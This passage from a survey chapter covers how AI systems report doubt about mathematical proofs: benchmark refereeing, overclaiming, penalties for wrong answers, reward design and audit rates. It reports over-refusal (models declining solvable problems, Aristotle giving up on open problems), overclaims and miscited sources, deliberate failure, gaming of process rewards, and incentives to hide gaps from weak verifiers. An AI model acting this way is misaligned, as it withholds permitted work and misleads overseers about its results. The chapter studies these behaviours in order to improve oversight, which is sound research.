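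First Proof organised formal refereeing for its second batch, in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems, and at least two experts graded each solution. The systems delivered 39 of a possible 40 solutions. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes the system that missed one, attributes the missing solution to repeated timeouts. So no system left a problem blank by choice, even though no solution passed on three of the ten problems and no system made substantial progress on one of those three.

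Referees repeatedly found that the solutions covered routine parts in detail and glossed over the hardest steps. In some solutions, the model asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and in others it cited papers that didn't contain the result. The amount of detail was a misleading guide to how well the model had supported its argument. Greiffenhagen found that experienced referees slow down where the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. They may therefore catch such a step, but a reader from another field may believe that the argument is standard.

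### Penalties for wrong proofs

First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for its third batch, in October 2026, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores run from −1 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as correct, and declining to answer earns 0.

Siege, a system provided by Anthropic and built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten and got seven right. Each problem was solved by at least one system, so the five that Siege declined were solvable.

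Under the scoring rule given earlier, with L points lost for each wrong proof, GPT-6 Astra scores 7 − 3L and Siege scores 3 − 2L. When L is 1, they score 4 and 1. Siege scores higher only when L is above 4, but both totals are then below −5, so an overseer would do better to rely on neither. Siege declined half the problems, yet only 60% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 70% of GPT-6 Astra's. However, the systems use different models, so we can't tell from this comparison how Siege would have done if it had answered everything.

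A model may also refuse for reasons that have little to do with its ability to prove the result. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) reports that Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, had a "propensity to give up on open problems". The mathematicians using it asked for an outline first, turned hard steps into separate lemmas, or restated a problem so that it was not recognisable as open. Aristotle eventually solved all eight problems they had chosen. An overseer who had accepted the early refusals would have concluded that the problems were too hard for it.

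### A refusal that names the gap

A prompt can let a model give a partial proof when it can't give a complete one, instead of refusing. *Discover and Prove* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model not to hide gaps and to state whether its solution is complete or partial. Acceptable partial results include a key lemma or a full proof of some cases, so the even case in step 12 might qualify.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tested how often models take such an option. They randomly selected 200 recent papers containing an apparently open conjecture, took one conjecture from each, and asked OpenAI's models for a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved". An unresolved answer had to include the strongest results the model had established and "a precise statement of the remaining gap". They also told the models that a claimed proof with a gap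 was far worse than an honest "unresolved". If a conjecture stayed unresolved, they gave it to a second and then a third model, along with the earlier attempts.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 118 (59%) |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 92 (78%) |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 75 (82%) |

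In every pass, the models gave the "unresolved" verdict for most of the conjectures they received. This suggests that a model will report that a proof is incomplete when the prompt makes that acceptable, although Jenne and colleagues didn't test the prompt without that option.

Of the 125 proposed proofs and counterexamples, about 20 (16%) failed a review by a new instance of the model that wrote them. No experts checked the ones that passed. A model that missed an error while writing a proof may miss it again in review, so the true failure rate is probably higher.

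In later passes, models proposed resolutions for 43 of the 118 conjectures the first model had left unresolved. Seven of the eleven proofs in the third pass built on the earlier attempts, which suggests the partial results were useful. But the third model was also stronger, and nobody tested it without the earlier attempts.

Naming one gap doesn't guarantee that the rest of the argument is sound. Unresolved answers typically contained five to eight proved statements and read as nearly finished, but neither their length nor the number of proved statements predicted success in the next pass. According to one third-pass answer, an inequality at the core of the previous attempt was false. Another ruled out a route that both earlier attempts had proposed. These are also models' judgments, but they show why an overseer can't assume that the stated gap is the only one. Work spent filling it could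 be wasted if another step is false.

### Claims that go further than the argument

A partial result is useful only if the model describes its scope correctly. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. The models worked on each problem for up to 12 hours and were supposed to write reports that distinguished established results from conditional conclusions, heuristics and remaining gaps. Four other runs of AI models then judged every report and recorded an overclaim when the model claimed more completeness, generality or verification than its argument supported.

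Three faults were typical, and all could occur in the twenty-step proof. A model may present a conditional result as unconditional, by claiming to have proved the theorem when it has shown only that the theorem follows from step 12. It may check finitely many cases and claim infinitely many, for example by testing odd n up to 1,000 and stating the lemma for every n. Or it may make a general claim without handling an exceptional case, for example by stating the lemma for every n after proving it only for even n.

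The table shows the share of reports with an overclaim, among those where the judge reached a verdict on the question.

| Model that wrote the report | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 46% | 40% | 73% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32% | 16% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 53% | 20% | 74% | 68% |
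| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 37% | 82% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30% | 73% | 93% | 77% |

The judges disagree too much for any single figure to be reliable. Kimi K3 flagged overclaims in 16% of GLM-5.3's reports, while GLM-5.3 flagged them in 72% of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave no verdict, and its 100% overclaim rate for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is based on only 18 reports. But every judge flagged overclaims in at most 10% of reports from each OpenAI model and at least 16% from every other model, so the difference between these groups is probably real.

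GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 solved similar shares of the problems (7.0% and 6.1%, averaged over the judges), yet Kimi K3 overclaimed many times more often. The number of problems a model solves therefore doesn't fully explain how accurately it reports its results. The difference might come from training or from the software used to run the models, since the OpenAI models ran in a different program from the others.

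One problem was to determine whether the error in Linus Pauling's formula for counting certain arrangements on a network disappears as each point gains more connections, however large the network is. All four judges found that GPT-6 Astra proved the full claim. Qwen3.8-Max proved it only when the network wasn't too large relative to the number of connections, and Kimi K3 reduced part of the problem to an estimate that it couldn't prove. Either partial result could help the next person to work on the problem, but would mislead them if the model's report left out the size limit or the unproved estimate.

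Models can also overstate how well they have verified a result. On a counting problem, Kimi K3 compared its program with a brute-force calculation and the two agreed, but both used the same wrong convention. The model could accurately have reported that the two programs agreed, but not that the result was verified.

Models do sometimes state their scope precisely. Jenne and colleagues noticed that some counterexamples came with a paragraph explaining that they refuted the conjecture exactly as written, then suggesting changes to the wording that would exclude them. One model labelled a graph with a single point a "literal counterexample", so a reader can see that the conjecture may need only a small correction.

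Developers choose how much of a model's report to publish. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed 63% as fully solved and claimed special cases of another 27%. That distinction is useful, but the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published summaries of its attempts for only ten of the results. Mathematicians working on the other 3,600 or so problems learned little about which approaches had failed.

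### Sorting the doubts of a checker

Anyone who checks a proof must also report doubts accurately. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of ten proofs that OpenAI released on August 1, 2026. It sorts the findings into four outcomes, and the table applies them to the odd case in step 12.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example in step 12 |
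|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | The reviewer has established a false statement or an invalid inference | The inequality fails at n = 7 |
| Unresolved gap | A necessary step lacks the justification a reader needs to verify it | The proof gives no usable argument for odd n |
| Expository omission | A derivation is missing, but a reader can recover it without changing the claim | The odd case takes a reader ten minutes to fill in |
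| Verification incomplete | The check didn't go deep enough to support a judgment | The reviewer hasn't worked through the odd case |

The audit found no remaining confirmed errors in any of the ten principal results. Lean has also checked formal versions of all ten, with no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) in the main proofs, so the remaining doubts are mostly about the written arguments and whether they match the formal statements.

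In Chapter 10 of the manuscript, an optimisation is described as "direct" without the steps being shown. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as an expository omission. Chapter 8 is harder to classify. One reviewer recommended minor revision, while another wanted major revision because several passages of analysis were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. The audit lists the chapter as incompletely verified, with possible gaps, and does not average the two recommendations. Averaging them would have hidden that one reviewer had named passages that still needed work.

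Chapter 6 shows that a precise doubt can be settled quickly even when it is mistaken. An early review reported that a condition in one lemma was reversed. The condition concerned the probability that an event fails, which the manuscript marked with a bar over the symbol. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability of success. Comparing one formula with the original resolved the objection. This would have been impossible if the reviewer had reported only low confidence in the chapter.

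Aletheia's referee prompt had no verdict for incomplete verification, so the model had to call each proof correct, wrong or fixable, even if it couldn't follow a step. With a fourth verdict, the model could have reported which steps it couldn't check.

### Provable steps in failed proofs

A model that simply refuses to give a proof leaves out whatever parts it could have proved. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) splits textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 small tasks for Lean. In each task, the model has to prove one step and can assume everything established earlier in the solution.

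Three small models that specialise in formal proofs, given eight attempts at each target, proved 32–35% of the steps but only 3–4% of the complete exercises. Among the exercises that a model failed, 72–78% contained at least one step it could prove. That criterion is easy to meet because half of the exercises have seven or more steps. In 19–23% of the failed exercises, the model could prove at least half of the steps.

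The difference is larger for stronger general models. On a sample of 280 steps and the exercises they came from, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 88% of the steps but only 21% and 14% of the complete exercises, respectively. Part of the gap arises because a complete proof needs every step to succeed. A model with an independent 88% chance on each of seven steps would prove all of them only about 40% of the time. To prove a complete exercise, the model must also find the steps, which the textbook supplied when they were tested individually.

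These results therefore show that when a model fails to prove a theorem, parts of it are often still provable, but not that the model would have found those parts by itself or identified which ones were missing. When a model has an outline, as Aristotle did once the mathematicians asked for one, it can present the steps it has proved and leave the rest for someone else to prove.

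## Which form of doubt is easier to game?

If a model's reward depends on the doubts it reports, training reinforces whichever reports get the most reward, whether or not they are honest. How easily the model can game the reward depends on what the overseer compares the reports with.

If a problem has an answer key, the key is enough to check a model's final confidence. If a model answers 42 with 58% confidence, the key shows whether 42 is right, and nothing the model writes can change the key. Step flags have no such key, so a person or another model has to judge whether, for example, step 12 was faulty. That judge can make mistakes or be misled by fluent writing. The model also sets where each step begins and ends, which gives it another way to influence the result.

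Final confidence loses much of this advantage on proofs, because someone has to judge the proof before anyone can score the confidence.

The table lists the main distortions and how good the evidence for each one is.

| Distortion | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declining too often | The model declines theorems it could prove | Measured |
| Always stating the average | The model states 58% for every proof, right or wrong | Measured in a milder form |
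| Failing on purpose | The model gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence | Measured, under badly designed rewards |
| Flagging everything | The model flags all twenty steps | Argued only |
| Flagging harmless steps | The model warns about routine algebra in step 3 but not about odd n | Observed in verifiers, only argued for a model's own flags |
| Folding a weak inference into a larger step | Steps 10 to 14 become one long step that skips odd n | Measured with step scores, only argued for flags |

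### Gaming the final answer

A heavy penalty for wrong answers can make a model decline far too often. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a model on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. A penalty of 10 points cut wrong answers to under 1%. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle.

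Under the earlier rule, a penalty of 20 makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above about 95%. The model trained with a penalty of 10 eventually answered about 90% of the easy puzzles and made hardly any mistakes, so declining all the easy puzzles was probably a poor policy even with a penalty of 20. Training may have got stuck, since the model with the lower penalty also declined 97% of the easy puzzles for a time.

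*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar failure. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 90% accuracy, the model's accuracy on the problems it answered peaked at 80% in one run and 77% in another. It declined even problems it always solved. With low penalties, it answered most of the problems on which its original success rate was too low to justify an answer. A refusal may therefore reflect the size of the penalty more than the difficulty of the problem.

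A judge that scores answers only on surface features gives models even more incentive to be evasive. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proves that if such a judge doesn't penalise abstention, a non-committal answer gets the highest reward. Models trained this way on legal questions became non-committal on every task and also gamed a diagnostic score meant to detect the problem.

Always stating the average success rate is a subtler distortion, because it produces perfect calibration. A proper scoring rule discourages it only slightly. For the ten proofs used earlier, six of which were right, a confidence of 0.6 for every proof gives an average squared error of 0.24, while the more informative ratings of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.20. Telling the better proofs from the worse ones therefore reduces the average error by only 0.04.

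*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after training with RLCR or DCPO, models mostly state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. This may not be a strategy for earning reward, since Wang and colleagues attribute it to models rarely trying other values.

A model can also fail on purpose if its reward puts too much weight on calibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, multiply the squared error in RLCR's reward by a weight k. A model that states its true chance p of being right then earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. If p is 30%, it earns 0.09 when k is 1 but −0.12 when k is 2. In the second case, it earns more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. They prove that the reward is safe only when k is at most 1.

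Tan and colleagues also saw this behaviour when training on practical datasets, where models gave up on some questions but not others. Rewards that met their conditions were resistant to it. As a further safeguard, an overseer with an answer key can see accuracy drop when a model fails on purpose.

### Gaming the steps

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on process reward model scores alone could reach rewards above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of answers right. Training on the content of a reasoning trace can likewise change what the model writes there.

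Some of the distortions are possible because a "step" has no fixed size. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that based 40% on the share of steps the PRM judged right and 60% on its verdict on the whole solution. A wrong solution with four right steps out of five earns 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. If the model splits the four right steps into nineteen smaller ones, the share rises to 19 out of 20 and the reward to 0.38, though the mistake is still there. Models trained on this reward did break simple operations into needless steps.

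Another reward had the opposite effect. It divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, so each step of a flawless twenty-step solution earned 0.05, while a solution written as one step earned 1. Models began to put their entire solution into a single step.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also saw models write one giant step, or no identifiable steps at all. They trace another problem to the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of the scores that follow. Introductory remarks about how to approach a problem tend to score well, so the model learned to write only those, without solving the problem. Training became much more stable when each step was credited with the lowest later score instead, and adding 10% of rewards based on an answer key reduced the gaming further.

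These models were responding to scores from a PRM, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment on a model rewarded for flagging its own steps, but the incentive would be similar. Suppose a model merges steps 10 to 14 of the twenty-step proof and flags the result. The flag counts as correct because the merged step does contain a gap, but the overseer has to read five steps' worth of argument to find it. If the model doesn't flag the merged step, a judge may overlook the gap for odd n among the sound algebra.

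Flagging every step is easier to prevent than flagging trivial doubts. A reward that counts only the bad steps a model catches makes flagging all twenty steps the best policy, but a small penalty for each flag removes that advantage. Guo and colleagues penalize overuse of the "uncertain" marker for the same reason. To discourage trivial doubts, a judge has to decide whether each one was reasonable, and a model that volunteers several may look candid.

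Rewarding good intermediate behaviour can also stop a model from finishing. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained partly on a judge's scores for each turn. Late in training the agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Phasing out the process reward partway through training fixed this. On three types of task, the agent then did about as well as one trained on outcomes alone (0.568 against 0.559), and on a fourth it improved far more.

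Process rewards don't always lead to gaming. A model trained with Rahman and colleagues' best PRM averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained with an answer key. But the reward was the PRM's verdict on the whole solution, given after it had critiqued every step, and strict formatting rules blocked the most obvious tricks. In a smaller comparison, a method that also used the individual step verdicts did better still, though it needed a penalty to stop the model from padding its solutions. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that PRMs are often better than ORMs for choosing among solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

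### Why an admitted fault is easier to check

Step flags are easier to check, which could make up for some of these weaknesses. A judge who reads "I haven't proved the odd case in step 12" only has to look at step 12, but would have to check the whole proof to verify "this proof is complete."

OpenAI has tested this idea with "confessions", reports that a model writes after its answer and that are rewarded only for honesty. An admission doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty can earn more reward than lying even if the judge is easy to fool. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge recognises it more than half the time, which should be easy when the model points to the evidence.

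In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the text and the model's confession. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The judge became worse at detecting these failures from the text alone. But the confessions became more accurate as training went on, and the model eventually admitted nearly all the failures.

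The result may not carry over to mistakes in proofs. The model could detect that it had only guessed the word counts, but most wrong steps in a proof probably look right to whoever wrote them. Barak and colleagues say models are more likely to fail to confess when they broke an instruction out of confusion than when they broke it deliberately. A confession can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

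### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards self-assessment

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to proofs. They trained an open model of the same name, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, to write a proof and then assess it by listing its faults and giving it a score.

Training began with a verifier, which learned to write an assessment of a proof and predict the score an expert had given it. Experts scored model-written proofs of competition problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). If the verifier predicted s′ and the expert's score was s, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it followed the required format.

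This reward had a loophole because it depended only on the verifier's score, not on the faults it identified. Suppose an expert gives the twenty-step proof 0.5 because of the missing odd case. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but wrongly flags a correct calculation in step 3, earns the full reward.

To discourage the verifier from inventing faults, Shao and colleagues trained a second check, called meta-verification. It reads the proof and the assessment, and decides whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. An assessment rates 0 if all its reported faults are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so invented faults reduced the reward. The average rating of the verifier's assessments, given by the trained check rather than by experts, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's predicted scores stayed just as accurate.

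The second check doesn't look for faults that the assessment leaves out. Its instructions are to accept an error analysis that reports no errors, even when the proof has obvious ones. The verifier is penalized for omitting a fault only if the omission also makes its predicted score wrong.

The model that writes the proofs earns

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment

provided the response follows the required format. The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment term is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the score the model gives its own proof and s is the verifier's, multiplied by the second check's rating. The table shows what different combinations earn if the second check confirms any real faults and rejects invented ones.

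| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | Calls it perfect | 0 |
| 0 (worthless) | Names a real fatal fault and gives 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (minor gaps) | Calls it perfect | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (minor gaps) | Names a real gap and gives 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 (sound) | Invents a fault and gives 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 (sound) | Recognises it as sound | 1 |

Admitting a failure always earns more than denying it when the verifier also finds the failure, but a sound proof earns much more than either. The reward therefore encourages the model to fix a gap if it can and report it otherwise. However, the model doesn't have to report every gap. If steps 12 and 17 are both fatally flawed, it can earn the full 0.24 by naming only step 12 and giving the proof a score of 0.

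Honesty here means agreement with the verifier. Suppose the model knows its proof has a fatal gap, and the verifier has a probability m of missing the gap and scoring the proof 1. If the model calls the proof perfect, its reward is 1 if the verifier misses the gap and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of m. If the model reports the gap, its reward is 0.76 if the verifier misses it, because the self-assessment then disagrees with the verifier's score, and 0.24 if the verifier finds it. The average is 0.76m + 0.24(1 − m), so reporting the gap gives a higher average reward only if m is below one half.

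If the verifier misses such gaps 20% of the time, reporting one earns 0.34 and hiding it earns 0.20. If it misses them 70% of the time, reporting earns 0.60 and hiding earns 0.70. Changing the weight of 0.24 would change these amounts but not the 50% miss rate above which hiding earns more.

Running the verifier several times lowers m. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a later system that also uses a second check to train its verifier, passes a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. If each check misses a gap 70% of the time and the checks are independent, all eight miss it only about 6% of the time. But requiring all eight to accept also rejects more sound proofs, about a third of them if each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same gaps, so m probably falls by less than this.

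DeepSeek's training seems to have made the model's self-assessments more honest. Before training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. After training, Shao and colleagues report, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs of problems it couldn't fully solve, though they don't say how often. Using a lot of computation, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as judged by experts. But competition problems have known solutions and experts who can grade them. On research problems, the verifier is more likely to miss a gap, so the model starts to benefit from hiding one.

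### When nobody can find the false step

A step flag can fail even if the model is honest and the judge is careful, because some arguments have a false step that neither can find.

Suppose a dishonest model, Alice, claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into twenty ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Another model, Bob, can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. But to identify which one, he would have to find a factor, and no known method does that in a reasonable time.

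Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They first noticed it in experiments on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims, another chooses a claim to challenge, and they repeat this until a person can judge what remains. In the prime number example, Bob usually loses if he has to pick the false claim, because most of his guesses will be true claims.

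Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express his doubt as probabilities instead. Alice, the prover, lists her claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of Bob's error. At the last level, humans judge whether the claim is true.

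Suppose exactly one of Alice's twenty claims is false and neither model has any information about which one. Bob gives each claim a 95% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 95% is too low, she gains 0.05 in nineteen cases out of twenty and loses 0.95 in the other, so her average gain is 0. She could gain on average only by finding the false claim, which would expose her own deception.

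Bob can still reject the whole argument. He gives a joint probability for the claims, so he can say that exactly one is false without saying which. The argument then has a 0% chance of being sound, although each claim has a 95% chance of being true. This is the lower end of the range given earlier for steps that may not be independent. A list of flags couldn't express this doubt, because flagging none of the claims would hide it and flagging all of them would exaggerate it.

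Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the method works under several assumptions:

- An honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim that could come up.
- Her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion.
- Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The extra amount grows exponentially with the number of claims considered at once, so each round can involve only a few.
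- Human judgment must be right about the small claims at the end, and training must bring both models close to their best strategies.

Stability is the hardest condition for a proof to meet. It requires that if each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a proof that needs all of its twenty steps, one error can overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 20. The method saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims, so it suits arguments with redundant evidence better than chains of necessary steps.

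If an argument isn't stable, Bob can still defeat it when it is false, but he can also defeat it when it is true by assigning slightly low probabilities to many claims. The method therefore rejects some sound arguments instead of accepting false ones. These are mathematical results, not experiments with trained models. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

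### How often to check the steps without flags

An overseer can discourage a model from hiding doubts by checking some of its unflagged steps at random and penalising it for any faults. These checks have to be independent of the verifier that supplies the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training records of a fixed verifier can't show which of the answers it accepted are wrong. If the verifier accepts a proof with a hidden gap, it records the same thing it would have recorded for a sound proof, so collecting more records doesn't help. When Moya and colleagues trained a language model with an imperfect verifier, reward rose while correctness fell, and adding independent audits of some answers reversed the trend.

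How many steps does the overseer have to check? Suppose that flagging a step costs the model 1 point, which also discourages it from flagging everything. If it leaves a faulty step unflagged and a check exposes the fault, it loses P points. Let e be the chance that the step is faulty, a the share of unflagged steps that the overseer checks, and d the chance that a check exposes a fault that is there. Leaving the step unflagged loses a × d × e × P points on average, so hiding the doubt doesn't pay if

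a > 1/(d × e × P)

The table assumes that checks expose 80% of faults. It compares a gap the model is certain about with a lemma it thinks has a 30% chance of being wrong.

| Penalty P | Share to check, certain gap | Share to check, 30% doubt | Steps to read out of twenty, 30% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | 42% | 8.3 |
| 20 | 6.3% | 21% | 4.2 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 8.3% | 1.7 |

With a penalty of 50, the overseer can read fewer than two of the twenty steps on average and still make it worthwhile for the model to flag the doubtful lemma. At that rate, the model has no reason to flag a step with a 1% chance of being wrong, because leaving it unflagged has an expected loss of only about 0.03 points.

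A larger penalty lets the overseer check fewer steps, but it punishes honest mistakes more heavily, because a check shows that a step is faulty, not whether the model knew it was. The model may then refuse to write proofs. The model trained on Knights and Knaves refused every puzzle when the penalty reached 20. The chance d that a check exposes a fault matters just as much. If checks expose only 40% of faults, the overseer has to check twice as many steps. If nobody can find the false step, d is 0 and no amount of checking is enough. Checking individual steps also doesn't catch a case that the proof omits, and readers easily miss such omissions.

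An honest final confidence earns the most on average however small a share of proofs the overseer audits, as long as it picks them at random and applies the RLCR reward to them. If it audits one proof in a hundred, it reads each audited proof in full but averages only 0.2 steps per proof across all proofs. But the incentive to be honest is then very weak. A model that states 78% instead of an honest 58% loses 0.04 points on an audited proof, or 0.0004 averaged over all proofs, so even a slight reward for sounding sure would outweigh it.
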